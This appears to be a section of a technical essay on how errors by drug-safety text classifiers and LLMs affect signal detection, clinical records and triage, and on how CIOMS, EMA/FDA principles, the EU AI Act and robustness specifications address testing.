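Suppose 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention an event, compared with 200 of 20,000 reports for other drugs. The table shows how different errors would change this comparison. Missed reports never enter the database, so they also reduce the totals.

| Error | This drug | Other drugs | PRR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 1,000 | 200 of 20,000 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
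| Three quarters of event reports missed, all drugs | 5 of 985 | 50 of 19,850 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 5.0 |
| Three quarters of event reports missed, this drug only | 5 of 985 | 200 of 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| Event wrongly added to 1% of other reports, all drugs | 30 of 1,000 | 398 of 20,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Thirty welcome effects entered as harms, this drug only | 50 of 1,030 | 200 of 20,000 | 4.9 | 3.6 to 6.6 |

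The second row supports Scaboro and colleagues, because the ratio stays at 2 even though the classifier misses most of the reports. But the interval now includes 1, so analysts could no longer be confident that the true ratio is above 1. If reports arrive at a steady rate, collecting the same number of event reports would take about four times as long. Misses that affect all drugs equally therefore delay a signal but don't hide it permanently.

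False reports, by contrast, pull the ratio towards 1 even when they affect all drugs equally, because they add the same background to both sides of the comparison. This bias is a better reason to worry about them than the time they take to review.

The argument fails when misses are concentrated on one drug, as in the third row. A drug that really doubles the share of event reports would then appear safer than average. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the ratio would converge on the wrong value.

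This could easily happen with a new drug. An encoder fine-tuned on older posts won't have been trained on the drug's name, and patients may describe its effects in unfamiliar ways. Monitoring also matters most for new drugs, because trials are too small to reveal rare reactions. MacPhail and colleagues' templates can't show how large this effect is, because they name only long-established antidepressants.

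Rare reactions are another exception, because there may be few other reports to compensate for a missed one. A widely used rule requires at least three reports before a drug–event pair can count as a signal. If only three patients post about a reaction and the classifier finds each post with a probability of 67.6% (BioRedditBERT's recall on ordinary tweets), it will find all three only 31% of the time. The same model's recall is 48% on sentences that put the symptom after the drug without giving times, and at that rate it would find all three 11% of the time. These calculations assume that the classifier's results on the three posts are independent, which is unlikely if the patients use similar words.

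Similarly, CIOMS considers that a missed duplicate in a very large database has little or no effect on patient safety, while late detection of a very serious reaction to a widely used drug is very unlikely but could have dramatic consequences for public health. An average harm per error would hide this difference.

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, where false reports from just 30 pleased patients raise the PRR from 2 to almost 5. This could happen with a diabetes drug that many people also take to lose weight. A high ratio prompts someone to investigate, and anyone who reads the 30 original posts would notice that the patients are happy, so the error would only waste review time. Concentrated misses can go unnoticed indefinitely, because nobody investigates a ratio of 0.5.

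Scaboro and colleagues are right about common reactions to established drugs, provided that a delay is acceptable and the misses affect all drugs about equally. Testers can check the second condition by reporting a failure rate for each drug, because an overall rate doesn't show differences between drugs.

### Errors in one patient's record

Scaboro and colleagues don't extend their argument to health records, where a system processes each episode on its own and no other report can correct a miss.

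A developer can take the cost of each kind of error into account when setting the classifier's threshold. Let p be the probability that a text reports a reaction, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold for flagging a reaction is a probability of 50%. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, the threshold is about 2%. These thresholds work only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model assigns a real reaction a probability of 1% because the sentence contains "no", even the 2% threshold will miss it.

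Suppose a note reads "No fever, but a rash since starting amoxicillin." A model that treats "no" as negating everything after it will miss the rash. If the hospital relies on the model to update allergy lists, the list will omit the reaction, and the next doctor may prescribe amoxicillin again. In MacPhail and colleagues' templates, XLM-RoBERTa missed 59% of adverse drug events next to an unrelated negation, though those sentences imitated tweets rather than clinical notes.

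When a model misreads a denial, it records an event that did not happen. Suppose a note says that a patient has had no bleeding on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the model records a bleed. A pharmacist who opens the note can correct this in a minute. But if software copies the bleed into the patient's history, a later doctor may stop the warfarin, which would raise the patient's risk of stroke.

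In triage, a changed label affects how long a patient waits and can also delay other patients. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, 20 of them urgent, and a nurse needs three minutes for each. With perfect labels, the nurse finishes the urgent queue in an hour. Now suppose the wording of the messages causes the model to mislabel 10% of them. This is within the range of flip rates in published tests of reworded medical cases, although many of those cases were exam questions.

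The urgent queue now contains 18 urgent messages and 98 routine ones, and takes almost six hours to clear. The other two urgent messages are among 882 routine ones, which take about 44 hours to clear. So a model that marks too many routine messages as urgent can also delay urgent care, especially when few messages are urgent.

Human review reduces these risks, but CIOMS warns that review alone doesn't guarantee accurate output, and that reviewers can become complacent when a system is usually right. It suggests inserting simulated false positives during training exercises to see whether reviewers notice them. Templates would be a convenient source of such cases, since the tester knows the correct label in advance.

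### Observed errors and inferred harm

The harms described above are inferred from error rates. MacPhail and colleagues, Scaboro and colleagues and the triage experiments measured models' answers, and none of them checked whether a wrong answer harmed a patient. Some of the errors did occur on real medical records, including GPT-5.2's unsupported timing points on FAERS reports and the hypothetical events that GPT models flagged in hospital notes, but any harm from these errors is also inferred. Only incident investigations or studies of patients' outcomes can establish how often such errors lead to injury.

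Missed reactions are particularly hard to trace because a rejected post leaves nothing to investigate. A monitoring team can estimate how many it misses by reading a random sample of rejected posts. With the recall and precision of MacPhail and colleagues' BioRedditBERT, about 3% of rejected posts would be missed ADEs, so a sample of 1,000 should contain around 31. The team could then check whether the missed ADEs involve particular drugs or kinds of sentence.

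In a hospital, somebody has to connect a bad outcome with a label that a program assigned days earlier. CIOMS recommends giving users a simple way to report anomalies and telling them how the investigation is progressing. Such reporting would probably work better for false alarms, which users see, than for misses.

### What CIOMS recommends

The CIOMS report is a consensus document with no legal force. It defines robustness as a system's ability to achieve its objectives reliably while accounting for variations in data. Because AI changes quickly, the working group set out general principles instead of technical instructions.

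The chapter on validity and robustness recommends that test data cover the drugs, events, languages and types of reporter the system will encounter, and that developers analyse subgroups separately and read individual errors as well as calculate scores. Behavioural testing could provide these checks. In one of the chapter's examples, software that removes patients' names misses a full name preceded by "Mr". Such an obvious mistake could undermine users' trust even if overall recall is excellent. Missing "AF" is more forgivable, because even an expert may not know whether it is someone's initials or short for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

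For generative models, CIOMS suggests measuring how similar the outputs are when the same analysis is repeated. This would reveal random variation between identical runs, but not whether the model responds consistently to different wordings.

CIOMS comes closest to recommending a behavioural test in its discussion of updates, where it mentions keeping known pairs of inputs and correct outputs and checking them each time the system changes. A minimum functionality test is a set of such pairs. But the chapter doesn't mention templates or perturbations, or specify what the pairs should contain. A set built from 200 randomly chosen ordinary tweets would probably include no denied reactions, given how rarely MacPhail and colleagues found them.

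The chapter also explains why developers can't read precision off a test set with an artificially high number of positive cases. BioRedditBERT found 67.6% of ADE tweets and wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the others. The precision that follows from these rates depends heavily on how common ADEs are:

| Share of posts that report an ADE | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 |
| 8.75% (MacPhail and colleagues' tweets) | 0.72 |
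| 1% | 0.21 |

A template suite contains an even less natural mix of cases, so testers should use it to find failures and use a random sample of real posts to estimate precision.

### How much testing the risk justifies

CIOMS and the drug regulators agree that riskier models should be tested more. CIOMS describes a framework from a January 2025 FDA draft for AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about drugs. The developer first defines the question the model will help answer and how people will use its output. The model's risk then depends on how much influence its output has compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be.

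The same ADE classifier can therefore be low-risk or high-risk, depending on how it is used. If it only suggests extra posts to a team that also reads the official reports, a miss leaves the team no worse off. If it decides which official reports go unread, it has much more influence, and a miss can remove evidence the team would otherwise have had. In that case, a developer should test denials, the order of events and unfamiliar drug names much more thoroughly. The steps CIOMS summarises help a developer judge the risk but don't specify which sentences to test.

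When errors appear in a system already in use, CIOMS recommends a response proportionate to the risk. For example, if a program that identifies serious cases starts missing some, staff could review every case it labels non-serious until they understand the problem. For planned changes such as retraining, CIOMS points to an approach that regulators in the US, Canada and the UK have described for medical devices. The developer writes down in advance what will change, how they will test the new version and what the change might put at risk. A fixed behavioural test suite would suit such a plan, provided nobody trains the new version on the suite's cases.

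*Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), published jointly by the European Medicines Agency and the FDA, is shorter and more general. Its ten principles cover AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage of a drug's life, including after it reaches the market. The seventh lists robustness among the qualities that good development promotes. Under the eighth, developers should assess the complete system, including how people interact with it, using data and measures that suit its intended use. The ninth calls for scheduled monitoring. None of the ten names a particular kind of robustness test, so a developer could cite a template suite as evidence of good testing but could also follow the principles without one.

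### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does legally require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. This requirement doesn't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives two new dates for the rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review places medical devices in this second group.

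Many drug-safety classifiers may not fall under the duty. Another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, expects in *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) that the high-risk rules will not apply to most uses of AI in developing and monitoring medicines. A program that searches tweets for side effects is unlikely to count as high-risk, although missing a dangerous reaction could affect far more people than an error in one clinic's triage.

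Article 15 also does not specify how a developer should demonstrate robustness. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, argue that the Act is too general to guide testing for particular medical uses. They criticize US rules on health software, which focus on disclosing how predictive tools work, for the same reason. Technical standards may eventually provide this guidance in Europe.

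The most explicit request for perturbation tests comes from outside drug regulation. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) is a reporting guideline from a working group of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. It asks researchers who use LLMs to report whether they tested the effect of typing errors, ambiguous phrasing and small prompt changes, and what they found. Those who didn't should explain why, though the guideline acknowledges that such tests may be less relevant when inputs and prompts are tightly standardised. It covers only reporting and doesn't set a standard that a model must meet.

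### Deriving tests from the task

Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task. It lists the conditions that will occur in use and could make the model fail. Developers would then turn each condition into a few measurable tests.

Their proposal concerns foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Xian and colleagues examined over 50 that use biomedical data and found that 31.4% came with no robustness assessment. The most common evidence of robustness, given for 33.3% of the models, was similar performance on several data sets. This evidence is weak because usually nobody knows how the data sets differ, and a model could fail on denials in all of them. Only 9.8% of the models had been evaluated on data from other sites, and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data.

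One of their two examples is a pharmacy chatbot for medicines that people can buy without a prescription. Its specification includes:

- conversations of up to 12 turns
- missing patient information
- dosage limits and drug interactions
- typing errors and paraphrases
- drugs that don't exist
- requests for prescription medicines, which the chatbot should refuse

Many robustness tests in machine learning allow any change up to a certain size, such as three altered letters. This makes it easier to prove general statements about a model, but it treats all small changes alike. Changing "10 mg" to "40 mg" alters one character and quadruples the dose, while replacing "acetaminophen" with "Tylenol" alters almost every letter and leaves the medicine the same. A specification instead starts from which changes are likely in practice and what they would mean medically.

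CheckList's table of capabilities has a similar purpose, and the two methods work well together. CheckList starts with language abilities such as negation. A specification starts with the model's job, which makes a tester more likely to include conditions such as a newly approved drug or a rumour about a medicine. Part of a specification for an ADE classifier might look like the example below.

| Condition | Test | Result of failing |
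|---|---|---|
| A newly approved drug | Replace a familiar drug name with the new one; the label should stay the same | Missed reports of one drug |
| A drug that some patients take to lose weight | Pair posts about welcome and unwelcome weight loss | False reports for one drug |
| News that a regulator is investigating a drug | Mix speculation about the drug with reports from its users | A false surge of reports |
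| Hurried typing | Misspell words at the rate found in real posts; the label should stay the same | Missed reports of many drugs, so later signals |

Xian and colleagues offer no experiment showing that specifications lead to safer models. Their examples also contain no pass marks. They describe the imaginary chatbot as "extensively tested" with typing errors but don't say how many failures would be acceptable. They want the research community to agree on specifications, which would help prevent developers from leaving out conditions their models handle badly.

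For drug-safety monitoring, the PRR offers one way to set a pass mark. If the classifier finds a share r₁ of the event reports for one drug and r₀ for all the others, and there are few false reports, then

observed PRR ≈ true PRR × r₁ / r₀

If a monitoring team wants a true PRR of 2 to appear as at least 1.5, r₁ must be at least 75% of r₀. A classifier that finds 68% of event reports for drugs in general would then have to find at least 51% for each drug. Measuring the share found for one drug to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 independent test cases for that drug, and more if many come from the same template.
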